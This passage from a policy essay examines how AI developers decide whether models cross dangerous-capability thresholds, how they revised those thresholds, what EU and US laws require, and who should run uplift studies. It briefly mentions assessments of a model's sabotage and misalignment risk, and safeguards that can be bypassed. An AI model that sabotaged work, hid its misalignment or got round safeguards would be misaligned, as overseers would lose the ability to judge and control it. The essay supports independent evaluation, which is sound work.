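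Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 exceeded the threshold, though it had not established that it did. Part of its evidence was its 2025 planning trial, which was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely but gave a good reason to take the possibility seriously. The safeguards were aimed at a narrow range of dangerous content and at theft of the model, so applying them unnecessarily would have done fairly little harm. Under the decision rule, Anthropic's choice looks right even if danger was unlikely.

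OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" in biology under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and added the matching safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice the level of help that rating describes. OpenAI's newer governance framework describes a general practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". The company also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to use it. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking when it announced that it could not rule out capabilities at its "Critical" level.

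"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for safeguards that impose little burden, but it doesn't specify how probable the danger must be before a company acts. Read literally, it would cover every model, because no test can show that the probability of danger is zero. The companies must have some higher probability in mind, and two of them could use the same phrase even if one acts at 2% and the other at 30%.

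The phrase also becomes less useful as tests stop distinguishing between models. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less depended on that judgement.

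Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two chemical and biological thresholds, one for known kinds of weapon and one for new kinds. Anthropic treats only the first as reached, and keeps the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4. The card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a large improvement in biologists' plans, though none was fully viable. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the second threshold.

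Both statements can be true, because the threshold requires a model to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic had introduced that wording on 26 May, two weeks before the card came out, to follow the threat more closely. According to a tracker's summary, ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new version may well describe the danger better, but it is harder to meet in one respect, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. When a company changes a threshold shortly before judging a model against it, it should publish its verdict under both versions.

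A company can also act without any threshold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Since April, its policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

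### What laws and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code lists human uplift studies, question sets and red-teaming as suitable evaluation methods, but it doesn't require uplift studies or set a limit on acceptable uplift.

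California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk also sets a rough baseline by excluding risks from information that people can get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion writes into law the argument about information that is already online and has the same weakness, so its effect depends heavily on how courts interpret that phrase.

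Paskov and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires public reporting of safety evaluations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a January 2025 draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers to assess misuse in terms of marginal risk. None of these documents sets a numerical level of uplift or requires a randomised trial.

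SB 53 may discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. It holds them to their own frameworks, and SaferAI's researchers say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act on "meaningful" uplift, but a company that promised to act when success rates double could be fined if a single trial showed that increase and it did nothing. A regulator could correct this by requiring every framework to state a numerical threshold and explain it, while letting companies choose different numbers.

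### Who should run and check the studies?

Even an honest developer weighs its own losses rather than society's. Suppose failing to restrict a dangerous capability does society 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction, but the developer would bear only a quarter of the harm from an attack and all the harm from a restriction. For the developer, the failure is only five times as bad as the needless restriction, so it would wait until the probability of danger was about 17% before restricting the capability, instead of about 5% if it weighed society's losses.

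McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can happen when companies produce the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, tobacco companies paid for flawed research, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but they describe subtler problems, such as reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Commercial deadlines also leave testers little time to notice mistakes.

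Outside researchers also depend on developers, because only the developer of a closed model can provide a version without safeguards. Paskov and colleagues heard that contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but that getting such a contract depends on bargaining power. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons. SaferAI gave all 12 companies it assessed a score of zero on committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, and gave seven of them zero on internal audit.

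Anthropic has partly addressed this problem. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the requirement that reviewers be "free of major conflicts of interest". This is an improvement, although reviewing a report is a much weaker check than repeating the study behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, which may catch errors but can hardly count as independent.

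Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their models' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. For uplift studies, developers could pay into a common fund, and a government institute could choose the researchers, approve the smallest effect of concern and see all the data. The institute could keep dangerous details secret and still publish the design, the interval estimate and the conclusion, whatever the result.

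RAND's hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can commission such work, but the trial tested models with their safeguards on. A law requiring developers to supply unrestricted versions for approved trials would allow testing without those safeguards.
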